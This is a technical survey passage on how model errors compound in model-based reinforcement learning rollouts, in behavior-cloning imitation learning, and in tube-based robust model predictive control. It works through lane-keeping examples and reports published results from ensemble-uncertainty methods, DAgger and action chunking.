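*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) addressed the errors that accumulate over a rollout. MBPO and MACURA pick a random network at every step, which treats the networks' disagreement as randomness in the environment. Over many steps, the simulated states spread out much more than the real ones would.

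The Infoprop method treats the networks' predictions as noisy measurements of one true distribution. It combines them into a single estimate and treats their disagreement as measurement noise. For each simulated state, it calculates how much uncertainty remains about the corresponding real state. This uncertainty, measured in bits, is the information lost in that step, and the losses add up along the rollout.

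Infoprop ends a rollout when a single step loses more information than 99% of one-step predictions on the real data, or when the total lost over the rollout exceeds 100 times the loss of a very good prediction (one at the boundary of the best 1%). A rollout made up entirely of such predictions could therefore run for 100 steps. The method applies both limits to each state variable separately and stops as soon as any variable exceeds either limit.

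On Hopper, Infoprop's rollouts ran for up to 100 steps, the maximum the experiment allowed, compared with 11 for MBPO and at most 10 for MACURA. When the researchers let all three methods run for up to 100 steps, MBPO's predicted states spread out widely, MACURA's were better at first but also became unreliable, and only Infoprop's stayed consistent. Infoprop's rollouts were also much longer on average on every other robot in the main comparison except Ant, and its policies performed at least as well as MACURA's.

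But more accurate rollouts did not always train a better policy. On Humanoid, Infoprop became unstable late in training, although its simulated data still matched the real data. On Hopper, tightening the single-step limit from 99% to 97% produced the cleanest data but made learning unstable throughout, while loosening it to 99.99% made learning more stable. MACURA also became unstable when its threshold was too strict. In both cases, the researchers suspect that the value function overfits when it trains repeatedly on such data. Infoprop trained stably even at 97% once its policy and value networks used layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size.

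The same kind of rule can help train the world model itself. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), the model trains on its own multi-step predictions, and each rollout ends when the average uncertainty reaches a threshold, but never before the fourth step. The threshold is the model's uncertainty, at the end of a warm-up phase, at a step the designer chooses, such as the sixth.

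### The case for long rollouts

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try out its policy before deployment. Methods usually keep rollouts short and penalize actions that are rare in the data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) argues that without such penalties, short rollouts are riskier than long ones.

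Their argument concerns the value function. The agent values an action by summing the model's predicted rewards over an H-step rollout and adding γ^H·Q, where Q is the learned value of the final step. Q is often too high for unfamiliar actions, so the policy learns to prefer them. An agent that keeps acting in the real environment would try these actions and find that they earn less than Q predicts, but an offline agent can't. Longer rollouts reduce the weight of Q. With γ = 0.99, its weight is 95% after 5 steps and less than 1% after 500. The agent then depends more on the model's predicted rewards, which helps only if they are more accurate than Q.

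The algorithm, NEUBAY, uses an ensemble of 100 networks and treats each as one possible version of the real environment. Each rollout uses a single network throughout, and the policy has a memory, so the agent can learn to infer from experience which version it is in. Layer normalization inside the world model limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so its distance from the starting point grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. Without layer normalization, the predicted states began to diverge after about 10 steps on one dataset for HalfCheetah, a running robot.

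A rollout starts from a recorded state and ends when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. The only other limit is the length of the task. In 21 of the 23 tasks that last 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, depending on the task, and the longest rollout was between 256 and 1,000 steps.

Ni and colleagues then lowered the threshold, stopping each rollout when disagreement reached the 99.9th, 99th or 90th percentile of its values on the recorded data. If a rollout resembled the data and its steps were independent, these thresholds would stop it after about 1,000, 100 and 10 steps on average. Real rollouts usually visit less familiar states, so they stop sooner. The table shows average scores on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores roughly 100.

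| Benchmark | Highest disagreement in the data | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, simulated robots (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
| NeoRL, simulated robots (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
| Adroit, robotic hand (3 datasets) | 42.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| AntMaze, four-legged robot in a maze (4 datasets) | 43.2 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 32.7 |

At the strictest threshold, scores fell to nearly zero on 16 datasets. In these failures, the value function greatly overestimated what the policy would earn.

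This is strong evidence that NEUBAY needs long rollouts, but not that every offline agent does. The best competing model-based methods, which penalize uncertainty in some way, scored higher on average on every benchmark: 83.6 against NEUBAY's 80.1 on D4RL's simulated robots, 73.3 against 64.7 on NeoRL's, and 64.9 against 28.8 on the full set of AntMaze tasks. NEUBAY had the highest average score so far on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of those improvements were statistically significant.

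NEUBAY's results depended heavily on the type of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets, where copying the recorded behaviour works poorly. It was also among the best on 5 of the 7 medium-quality datasets with moderately varied behaviour, but on only 3 of the 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow behaviour. Penalising uncertainty sometimes helped with narrow data, raising the score on one Hopper dataset from 54.2 to 105.8, but it made results worse in the mazes. Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which is common practice on these benchmarks but impossible for an agent that has only recordings.

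MBPO's poor result with 200-step rollouts is consistent with these findings. Its rollouts had a fixed length and continued even where the model had no data, whereas NEUBAY's stop there. MBPO's agent also kept acting in the real environment, which corrects an inflated value function and removes the main reason for long rollouts.

In both cases, the best length depends on whether the model or the value function is less reliable, as it did for the planners in linear systems. Jiang and colleagues' result favoured shorter horizons, but their agent had no value function beyond its horizon and did not check where its model was unreliable.

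### How far an ensemble can detect its own errors

All the ensemble methods depend on disagreement being high where the model is wrong, which is often the case. On one HalfCheetah dataset, for example, Ni and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between estimated uncertainty and accumulated prediction error.

Infoprop has also been tested on hardware. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) describe a small one-wheeled robot that used Infoprop to learn to race. After 11 minutes of real driving, its policy substantially outperformed a conventional MPC controller.

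Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share. Suppose every network in the lane agent's ensemble has the form x⁺ = a·x + u and learns only the number a, while a steady crosswind pushes the vehicle by 0.1 at each step. If the recorded offsets are spread evenly around the centre of the lane, every network learns a value of a close to 1.1. With more data the networks agree almost perfectly, but each one-step prediction is still off by 0.1. For a fixed sequence of actions, the rollout's error exceeds 1 at the eighth step, but a rule based on disagreement won't end the rollout as long as the predicted offsets stay within the recorded range.

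Frauenknecht and colleagues state that epistemic uncertainty indicates model error only if the networks have enough capacity to represent the environment. Infoprop also assumes that the networks' predictions are right on average wherever it uses them. Even networks with enough capacity will all learn the same mistake if it is in their training data. This may be why Tian and colleagues' penalty on ensemble disagreement helped much less on the Wall task than correcting the task's wrongly recorded positions.

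How disagreement is measured also matters. The MACURA experiments included a simulated pendulum for which the researchers could calculate the model's real error everywhere. MACURA's pairwise measure was low roughly where the error was low. An earlier measure, applied to the same ensemble, compares one randomly chosen network with all the others combined. It was noisy, and it was low near the upright position, where the model was badly wrong. When MACURA used the earlier measure on Humanoid, the return climbed to about 7,000 and then training diverged.

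NEUBAY also scored higher with a larger ensemble. Its average score on D4RL's simulated robots was 80.1 with 100 networks, 71.6 with 20, and 65.9 with 5.

Even a good uncertainty measure mostly ranks predictions by reliability, without giving the size of the error. MACURA sets its threshold relative to the model's uncertainty on familiar states, so the threshold is too high if the model is poor even there. This seems to have happened on Walker, where MACURA needed a scaling factor of 0.3, compared with 30 on Hopper.

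Filtering can't fix a badly designed model either. On the DeepMind Control Suite, Barkley found that MBPO variants that filter, penalize or reject uncertain predictions fail in the same way as the original unless they also adopt FTFL.

The researchers who developed MACURA and Infoprop have also used ensembles to avoid accidents during learning. In one system, a second policy replaces dangerous actions with the nearest safe ones and treats entering an uncertain region of the model as a failure. The system had about a hundred times fewer failures than methods that only keep the expected number of failures below a set limit. However, it does not rigorously guarantee safety because it relies on sampled rollouts.

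## How errors compound when an agent imitates a demonstrator

Small errors also build up in agents that have no world model. In imitation learning, an agent learns a task from recordings of an expert, usually a person, doing it. The simplest method is behavior cloning, which trains a policy to choose the action the expert took in each recorded state. The policy doesn't predict what will happen next, but its actions determine which states it reaches, so its errors affect its later inputs, much as a world model's errors do in a rollout.

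In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) describes a policy of this kind steering a car in a video game. A person drives the course, and a linear model learns to turn each screen image into a steering angle. The model predicts the person's steering well, with similar error on training and held-out images. Yet the car soon drives off the road. The policy first steers a little differently from the person, and the car leaves the centre of the road. The person rarely drove away from the centre, so the training data contain few images from those positions. Another mistake is now more likely, and it takes the car to positions that are even rarer in the training data.

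### The quadratic bound

Suppose a task takes T steps and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average chance that the policy picks a different action from the expert in states the expert visits. If mistakes didn't affect later states, the policy would make Tε of them on average. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the policy's total penalty can instead exceed the expert's by an amount that grows with the square of T.

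To derive the bound, start the policy and the expert in the same state. Until the policy makes its first mistake, it visits the same states as the expert, so ε describes its behaviour. After that mistake it may be in a state that the recordings don't cover, where ε gives no information. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, which adds at most T. The chance of a first mistake at any given step is at most the error rate at that step, and over the whole task these rates add up to Tε. Writing J for the expected total cost, π for the policy and π* for the expert,

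J(π) ≤ J(π*) + Tε·T = J(π*) + T²ε

In a task of 100 steps with an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected cost is 0.1 if the car can undo every mistake immediately, but 4.9 if the first mistake takes it off the track for good. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the second figure to 18.8, almost four times as much. The bound is 10 for 100 steps and 40 for 200. A policy reaches the bound if it can go wrong only at the first step. In the 100-step task, it does so with a probability of 10% and then incurs a cost of 1 at each of the 100 steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is therefore tight.

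Bagnell suggests reading the horizon T as the time over which a single mistake can keep having effects, which can be shorter than the full task. A driver who drifts but is back in the centre of the lane three seconds later has a short horizon, even on a long journey.

### Corrections on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Like behavior cloning, it begins by training a policy on the expert's recordings. The policy then performs the task itself, and the expert names the action they would take in each state it reaches. The algorithm records the expert's action, but the car or game carries out the policy's. DAgger adds these new pairs of states and expert actions to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats. At the end it keeps the policy that did best in validation. If the learner drifts to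 the edge of the road in one round, the next round's training data include the actions the expert would take to steer back.

ε is now the error rate on the states that the learner visits, so it covers the states that follow a mistake. The important quantity is then u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

Imagine a run in which the policy acts for all T steps, another in which the expert takes over for the last step, another in which the expert takes over for the last two, and so on until the expert does everything. Each run differs from the one before in a single decision by the policy. That decision differs from the expert's with a probability that averages ε, and it then adds at most u to the cost. After T such changes,

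J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

In the 100-step example, if the penalty u for recovering from a mistake is at most 3, the bound falls from 10 to 0.3. If even the expert can't recover from a mistake, such as driving off a cliff, u can be as large as T and the bound is again quadratic in T.

Ross and colleagues prove that, after roughly uT rounds, at least one of DAgger's policies comes within a constant of this bound. The ε in their guarantee is the error of the best single policy on the combined states from all the rounds. It can be higher than the error on the expert's recordings, because one policy has to handle both ordinary driving and recoveries. As Bagnell describes the guarantee, either the combined data become too hard to fit or some policy along the way imitates the expert well.

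The researchers tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. Each round added one lap of training data, or about 1,000 images. Behavior cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover. Its policy fell off three or four times a lap, according to Bagnell. DAgger's policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

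In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning algorithm that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned policy therefore had no examples of Mario standing right against an obstacle, and it often got stuck there. The policy trained with DAgger learned to get unstuck and covered about 3,000 units per stage, where the average stage was 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Letting the expert make some of the moves in early rounds helped slightly, probably because the data otherwise contained too many examples of Mario stuck in the same places.

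DAgger requires an expert who can keep labeling the states the learner visits with correct actions, and it involves running poor early policies. Both are easier to do in a game than on a public road.

### When a longer task carries no penalty

The quadratic bound holds the per-step error rate ε fixed while the task length T grows. But a longer demonstration contains more examples, so ε may fall as T grows. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead hold the number of demonstrations fixed and find conditions under which the horizon penalty disappears.

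A simple case without randomness shows why. Suppose the learner chooses among Π policies, one of which is exactly the expert's. Let q be the chance that a policy departs from the expert at any point in a whole run. The chance that this policy nevertheless agrees with all n demonstrations is (1 − q)ⁿ, which soon becomes tiny. So if the learner picks any policy that agrees with every demonstration, then with probability at least 1 − p

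q ≤ ln(Π/p)/n

If the total reward in a run can't exceed R, the learner loses at most R times this amount. This bound doesn't include the length of the task. With a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the learner can be 95% confident that q is at most 1.7%, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

Foster and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for policies that output probabilities, provided that training maximises the probability of the expert's actions. This objective, called the log loss, is also the usual one for training language models to predict text.

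The result requires four conditions. First, the total reward must not grow with the task's length. This holds if the agent earns 1 for succeeding and nothing otherwise, but if it can earn 1 at every step, R equals T and the loss grows linearly. Second, the agent must use the same policy at every step. If it learned a separate policy for each step, ln Π would grow in proportion to T, and the loss would again grow with T. Third, the expert must be deterministic, meaning it always chooses the same action in the same state. Fourth, the learner must be able to represent the expert's policy, a condition called realizability. Foster and colleagues show that under these conditions, methods like DAgger can't in general do better than log-loss cloning without further assumptions about the policies.

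Realizability is the hardest condition to accept, and Bagnell considers it generally far too strict. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that robots and people differ in their bodies and senses, so a robot often can't copy a person everywhere. The paper argues that because the robot has to make some mistakes, it needs to interact with the environment. In the Mario experiment, for example, the expert had access to the game's internal state while the learner had only features of the image, so even unlimited recordings might not have been enough for the learner to copy the expert exactly.

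### Continuous actions

The calculation above also requires the learner to match the expert exactly. This is realistic when the action is a keypress or the next word in a text, but a learned policy will almost never output exactly the expert's steering angle. Every run then departs from the expert at the first step, so q is 1, and it is more useful to ask whether small departures stay small.

They may not, even in a system that corrects itself. Take an easier version of the lane example, in which any offset halves at each step without steering:

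x⁺ = 0.5x + u

The expert starts in the centre and never steers, so every recording shows x = 0 and u = 0. Suppose the learner ends up with the policy u = 0.6x + 0.001. On the recordings it is wrong by only 0.001. Nothing in them shows that the factor of 0.6 is wrong, because they contain no offsets. On the road, however, the policy and the system together give

x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.001

Offsets now grow by 10% at every step. If nothing limits the steering, the vehicle leaves the lane at the 49th step, although it would have stayed in the centre without any steering.

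This learner could have avoided the problem by choosing a policy that never steers. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed tasks that a learner can't solve this way. They use two systems that settle down if left alone, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would imitate the expert badly even on the recorded states. A policy that imitates well must react to the state, and its reactions destabilize at least one of the two systems, where small errors then grow exponentially.

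In the worst case, the error during the task is therefore larger than the best achievable error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds for every algorithm that learns only from demonstrations, as long as its policy responds smoothly to the current state and any randomness it adds doesn't depend on that state. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner that knew the system's dynamics could avoid the problem, though the procedures for doing so might take too much computation to be practical.

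The theorem concerns the worst task in a family, so a given cloned robot may not fail this way. Ordinary behavior cloning avoids the problem if the expert keeps the system stable and the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's path. If the system is unstable without control, the worst-case error grows exponentially for any policy learned from demonstrations alone, however complicated.

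In a simulation of one of the difficult stable systems, a standard cloned policy accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better, and it improved further when it executed four or eight actions at a time. Taking random actions or no action produced larger errors at first, but those errors didn't build up, and both ended with smaller errors than every learned policy.

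This result differs from Foster and colleagues' mainly in what counts as a small error. Their bound relies on the learner being unlikely to depart from the expert at all. With continuous actions, the learner can only keep its departures small, which doesn't limit how strongly it will react to a state the expert never visited. The exponential result doesn't apply to a language model that imitates text, because its actions are discrete, but such a model [can still be misled by errors in its own history].

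### Acting several times on one observation

Robot policies that output a batch of actions at once use action chunking. Here k is the execution horizon. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that executing a whole chunk without new observations can remove the exponential growth of errors.

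In the easier lane, the trouble came from the learner's reaction to its own offset. Suppose the learner expects its steering to halve the offset at each step. If we ignore the constant 0.001, it plans from an offset x to steer by 0.6x and then by 0.3x. The first action instead takes the vehicle to 0.5x + 0.6x = 1.1x, and if the learner looked again now, its next action would increase the offset further. If it carries out the second planned action without looking, the vehicle goes to 0.55x + 0.3x = 0.85x. The offset has shrunk after two steps, even though the learner predicted both steps wrongly. With the constant included, the offset never exceeds 0.017.

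Zhang and colleagues' theorem generalises this. If the system settles down without feedback, and the learner's policy is stable in the learner's own model of the system, then long enough chunks keep the error during the task within a constant multiple of the error on the expert's states, however long the task is. The required chunks are short, growing only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system's stability, and longer ones add little. The robot also has to execute the chunk, because predicting ten actions and using only the first doesn't avoid the exponential worst case.

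In a simulated task called Tool Hang, executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised success sharply even though the policy had the full state. Hidden information therefore couldn't explain the improvement.

Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy only chooses target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. For systems that are unstable without feedback, Zhang and colleagues change the data instead. They add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations but record the actions the expert intended, so the data include the expert's recoveries from small deviations. They leave the other demonstrations free of noise because noise shifts the average path. Unlike DAgger, this method takes only one round of data collection. On a simulated running robot, it worked about as well as methods that need repeated rounds.

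### Acting on old observations

A chunk commits the robot to a sequence of actions and bases most of them on an old observation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, August 2026) separates these two effects by testing delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on the observation from k steps earlier.

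The theory covers systems without randomness in which neither the system nor the policy magnifies differences. Suppose the robot's state is e away from where the expert would be. A policy that observes the state at every step may then choose an action that is wrong by e plus its own error ε, so the next state can be wrong by e + (e + ε). Ignoring ε, the error can double at every step, which multiplies it by 2^k over k steps. If the robot instead executes k actions from one observation, each action is wrong by at most e + ε, and the error after the whole chunk is at most (k + 1)e + kε. Ignoring ε again, the error is multiplied by at most k + 1 over the same k steps.

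Over a task of T steps, the loss of a step-by-step policy can therefore reach order 2^T·ε, while the loss with chunks of k steps is at most of order (k + 1)^(T/k)·ε. For 50 steps, ignoring constants, the step-by-step factor is 2⁵⁰, about 1.1 quadrillion. With chunks of ten it is at most 11⁵, about 161,000, and with chunks of 25 it is at most 26², or 676. Lazzati and colleagues prove the same upper bound for delayed policies, so the improvement doesn't require committing to a sequence of actions.

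These are worst cases, and 161,000 is far too large for a useful guarantee unless ε is tiny. The gap also depends on how the robot takes commands. When each action directly sets the robot's position, old errors mostly disappear at the next step, and the factors fall to the order of T² and T²/k, or 2,500 and 250 here.

The researchers then compared the policies on two sets of simulated robot-arm tasks, Libero and Robomimic, using human demonstrations. The table gives success rates in percent, with the best chunk length or delay for each method. The policy in the last column picks a random delay at every step.

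| Tasks | Latest observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

Fixed delays performed as well as chunking on Libero but worse on Robomimic, where random delays made up most of the difference. Lazzati and colleagues explain this by comparing a chunking policy to an ensemble. The chunking policy learns to predict the same action from observations of many ages, and using all of these predictions makes it more robust than relying on one. Combining several separately trained chunking policies helped even more, raising success on Transport from 12.6% to 41.5%.

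Chunks help partly because of how people move. In one Libero task, the demonstrators pause when the gripper reaches a drawer handle and then pull. The scene looks the same throughout the pause, so a policy that receives only the latest image can't determine how long it has been waiting. An observation from before the pause contains that information. Across Libero-90, observations from 10 steps earlier predicted the demonstrators' actions best. But chunks also helped on tasks where the latest observation was nearly as good a predictor, so pauses can't fully explain the benefit.

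The pattern was similar on a real robot arm, in three tasks with 50 trials per method. Policies with fixed delays did better than the step-by-step policy but generally worse than chunks, while policies with random delays did as well as chunks or better. All these experiments ran at 15 to 20 actions a second. At 50 to 60, delayed policies no longer matched chunks, perhaps because people can't revise their movements that quickly and consecutive recorded actions are part of the same movement.

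### When it helps to look less often

In these results, acting longer on one observation helps because the policy reacts badly to states the expert never visited, so it can help even when the policy's predictions aren't especially good. An agent that reacts correctly to its own errors has no such reason to delay its next observation. The original lane agent, for example, stayed in its lane by measuring its offset after every step, but left the lane when it took eight steps without measuring.

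The bounds also hold ε fixed as k grows, which favours the longest possible chunks. In practice, a single observation is less useful for predicting the expert's actions further into the future, so ε eventually rises. The best execution horizon depends on how quickly ε rises, which the theory does not specify.

Lazzati and colleagues' bounds also leave out disturbances. If a crosswind pushes the vehicle by 0.1 at every step, ten steps without a new observation add an error of less than 0.2 in the easier lane, where offsets halve at each step, but 1.59 in the original lane, where they grow by a tenth. A delayed policy responds to the wind k steps late, and in the original lane that delay can be enough to lose control of the vehicle. Chunking is therefore safest where something else, such as a robot arm's low-level controller, already corrects errors between observations.

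## How robust predictive control keeps a system safe with an imperfect model

Robust predictive control is a form of MPC in which the plan leaves enough room for a simple feedback rule to handle any model error up to a known size. The rule works like a robot arm's low-level controller, which corrects small errors while the arm carries out a plan made elsewhere. Even if the model is wrong at every step, the system is guaranteed to stay within its constraints, such as a car's lane edges or steering limit, as long as the errors don't exceed the known size.

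### How replanning can reach a dead end

Replanning after every step kept the lane vehicle close to the centre, but replanning doesn't always work. A planner checks constraints only up to its horizon, so a plan can meet all of them and still end in a state from which no later plan can meet them.

The lecture notes *Recursive feasibility* give an example that amounts to a vehicle approaching a wall. Its position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1, and it starts at position −1 with a speed of 1. Braking can reduce the speed by at most 0.25 per step. The planner looks three steps ahead and finds a valid plan in which full braking takes the vehicle to −0.1, then 0.55, then 0.95. When it plans again after the first step, no valid plan exists, because the horizon now includes the fourth step, where even full braking puts the vehicle at 1.1.

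The model in this example is exact, and the planner made no avoidable mistake. The vehicle started too fast, since the highest safe speed at position −1 is 0.975. With brakes that remove 0.3 per step, the vehicle stops in time and the planner always finds a plan.

A planner has recursive feasibility if finding a valid plan now ensures that it can find one at every later step. According to the notes, the failure arises at the edges of an invariant set, a set of states in which a suitable controller can keep the system forever. For the weaker brakes, the largest such set covers about 65% of the allowed combinations of position and speed. From the rest, the system will eventually break a limit whatever the controller does. *Oops! I cannot do it again* (2012) addresses how to test whether a given MPC controller can reach such a state.

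Model error creates dead ends even where the exact model has none. Suppose the lane agent plans one step ahead and steers only as much as the constraints require. At x = 0.95, it would drift to 1.045 without steering, so it applies u = −0.045 and expects to land on the edge, at 1. If w is +0.1, it lands at 1.1, even though it replanned at every step and each plan was valid according to its model.

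### Building the tube

*Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (Mayne, Seron and Raković, 2005) gives the standard method for handling model error. The method surrounds the planned path with a tube, a band that contains the real path under every model error within the assumed bounds, and requires the whole tube to meet the constraints.

The first step is to separate the plan from the error. The planned offset z follows the model exactly, with planned steering v:

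z⁺ = 1.1z + v

The real offset x differs from z by an error e = x − z. The vehicle's actual steering is the planned steering plus a correction in proportion to this error:

u = v + K·e

The number K is the feedback gain. Substituting this into the real system x⁺ = 1.1x + u + w and subtracting the plan gives

e⁺ = (1.1 + K)·e + w

The planned steering does not appear in this equation, so the error changes the same way whatever the agent plans. With K = −0.6, the equation becomes e⁺ = 0.5e + w. Feedback halves the existing error at every step, and the model's new error, w, adds at most 0.1. If |e| is at most 0.2, the next error is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. An error that starts within this range never leaves it, so the tube extends 0.2 to either side of the planned path.

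Next, the planner tightens its constraints to leave room for the tube. The real vehicle must satisfy |x| ≤ 1, so the plan must satisfy |z| ≤ 0.8. The correction can use up to 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 of the 0.4 steering limit, which leaves |v| ≤ 0.28 for the plan.

Finally, the plan must end in a terminal set, an invariant set in which a known controller can take over after the horizon. The simplest choice of controller uses the same gain, v = −0.6z, which halves the planned offset at each step. It stays within its steering limit as long as 0.6|z| ≤ 0.28, so the terminal set is |z| ≤ 0.467.

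The planner can start its path at any point z(0) within 0.2 of the vehicle's real position x. Suppose the vehicle is at the edge of the lane, x = 1, and the wind pushes it outwards by 0.1 at every step. The planned path starts at 0.8, and one valid plan begins with v = −0.28, which moves the planned position to 0.6. The vehicle applies −0.28 − 0.12 = −0.4, its full steering, and reaches 1.1 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.8. This is 0.2 from the planned position, on the edge of the tube.

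With several variables, the intervals become regions of space, but the steps are the same. Sieber, Zanelli and colleagues (2021), in *System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC*, write the system as x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, where A and B are matrices and W is the set of possible values of w. After i steps, the error lies in

W + (A + BK)W + … + (A + BK)^(i−1)W

where adding two sets means adding every point in one to every point in the other. In the lane, this gives 0.1, then 0.15, then 0.175, and so on towards 0.2. The tightened constraints allow every planned state that stays within the original limits whichever error from this set is added to it.

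### Why a valid plan always remains

The proof of recursive feasibility constructs the next plan from the current one. Suppose the current plan has offsets z(0), z(1), …, z(N) and steering v(0), …, v(N−1) that meet the tightened constraints, with z(N) in the terminal set. After the vehicle takes one step, the real offset is within 0.2 of z(1), whatever w was, because the error can't leave the tube.

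So z(1) is an allowed starting point for the next plan. The agent can reuse the rest of the old steering, v(1), …, v(N−1), which already met the constraints. This leaves the new plan one step short, so the agent appends the terminal controller's steering, −0.6·z(N). That steering is at most 0.28 in size, because |z(N)| ≤ 0.467, and it moves the planned state to 0.5·z(N), which is still in the terminal set. The shifted plan is therefore valid, and the same argument applies at every later step.

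The real system meets its constraints at every future step, because the offset is at most 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and the steering is at most 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.4.

The planner searches for a better plan than the shifted one, which only ensures that at least one plan meets the tightened constraints. If the search runs out of time, the agent can fall back on the shifted plan without losing the guarantee. The tightened constraints also limit the harm when the optimizer picks a plan that scores too well because of the model's mistakes. The vehicle still stays in its lane as long as the plan meets those constraints and the one-step error really stays below 0.1.

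A similar argument shows that the vehicle approaches the centre. Suppose the terminal value function, written here as a cost, falls at every step under the terminal controller by at least the cost of that step. Then the shifted plan has a lower cost than the old one, by at least the cost of the step just taken. *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control* (Raković and Mayne, 2005) uses this to prove that the planned path converges exponentially to its target. The real state converges to the tube around that target, which in the lane means an offset of at most 0.2. Persistent wind can hold the vehicle at that offset, so no controller of this kind can guarantee that it reaches the centre.

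### What the horizon contributes

The proof works for any horizon of at least one step, but the horizon affects which starting points have a valid plan. In the lane, a one-step plan can reach the terminal set from a planned offset of at most (0.467 + 0.28)/1.1, or 0.679. Adding the tube's 0.2 gives a maximum real offset of 0.88. With two steps, the planned path can start anywhere up to its limit of 0.8, so every position in the lane has a valid plan.

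| Planning horizon | Largest starting offset |
|---|---|
| 0 (terminal controller only) | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.88 |
| 2 or more | 1 (the whole lane) |

Raković and Mayne show that when the tube has a constant width, any starting point that works with one horizon also works with a longer one. *Feasible Model Predictive Control with Bounded Disturbances* (Hovd, 2006) shows how to calculate the region of workable starting points for each horizon, with and without disturbances.

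A larger terminal set can replace a longer horizon. The terminal controller can use a different gain from the tube, and Raković and Mayne choose the two separately. With a gentler terminal controller, v = −0.35z, all of |z| ≤ 0.8 is invariant, because the steering is at most 0.28 and each step reduces the planned offset by a quarter. A one-step plan then covers the whole lane. If the designer knows no terminal set except the exact centre, the plan needs a horizon of four.

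The lane is simple enough that safety doesn't require planning. The fixed rule u = −0.4x stays within the steering limit and takes the vehicle from the edge to at most 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. Planning lets the agent pursue other aims, such as a smooth path or a low cost, while staying safe. It also lets the agent operate safely from starting points where it must manoeuvre before a known controller can take over.

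The safety guarantee therefore comes from the invariant set and the feedback, while the horizon determines where the agent can start and how well it performs. *A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme* (Lorenzetti and Pavone, 2019) illustrates this division with a version of the tube method for systems with noisy sensors, where the tube also has to cover errors in the estimated state. The planner uses the estimated state only once, at the start. After that, each new plan continues from the previous planned state instead of from a new measurement. The system still meets every constraint, even though only the feedback responds to where it really is.

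How much a longer horizon improves performance depends on what lies beyond it. The earlier example used a penalty of z² + v² per step. If the terminal value function adds up the terminal controller's future penalties, the best two-step plan from the edge of the lane has a total penalty only about 0.4% higher than that of the best plan of unlimited length. In a task with detours or obstacles, the difference could be much larger. A wrong model can still make a longer plan perform worse than a short one, as it did for the lane agent that had learned a factor of 1.2, but the system stays safe.

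No horizon helps if δ, the largest possible one-step error, is too large. To keep the offset within c, the controller must be able to recover from an offset of c in the worst wind. Full steering then takes the vehicle to 1.1c − 0.4 + δ, which must not exceed c, so c can be at most 10 × (0.4 − δ). But the wind can also push the vehicle δ to either side of wherever the agent aims, so c must be at least δ. Both conditions can hold only if δ is at most 4/11, or about 0.364. If δ is larger, no controller can guarantee any bound on the offset, however wide the road is. The tube with K = −0.6 has a slightly lower limit of δ = 1/3, at which its corrections can require all the available steering.

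If the model is exact, the planner can get this guarantee from a longer horizon instead of a terminal set. Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann prove this for linear systems with a quadratic cost in *Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*. A state is viable if some sequence of actions from it meets the constraints forever. For any closed and bounded region strictly inside the set of viable states, a sufficiently long horizon keeps the system feasible and stable from every start in that region. In the wall example, a horizon of four would have shown at the outset that no valid plan existed.

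### Why the plan has to include the feedback

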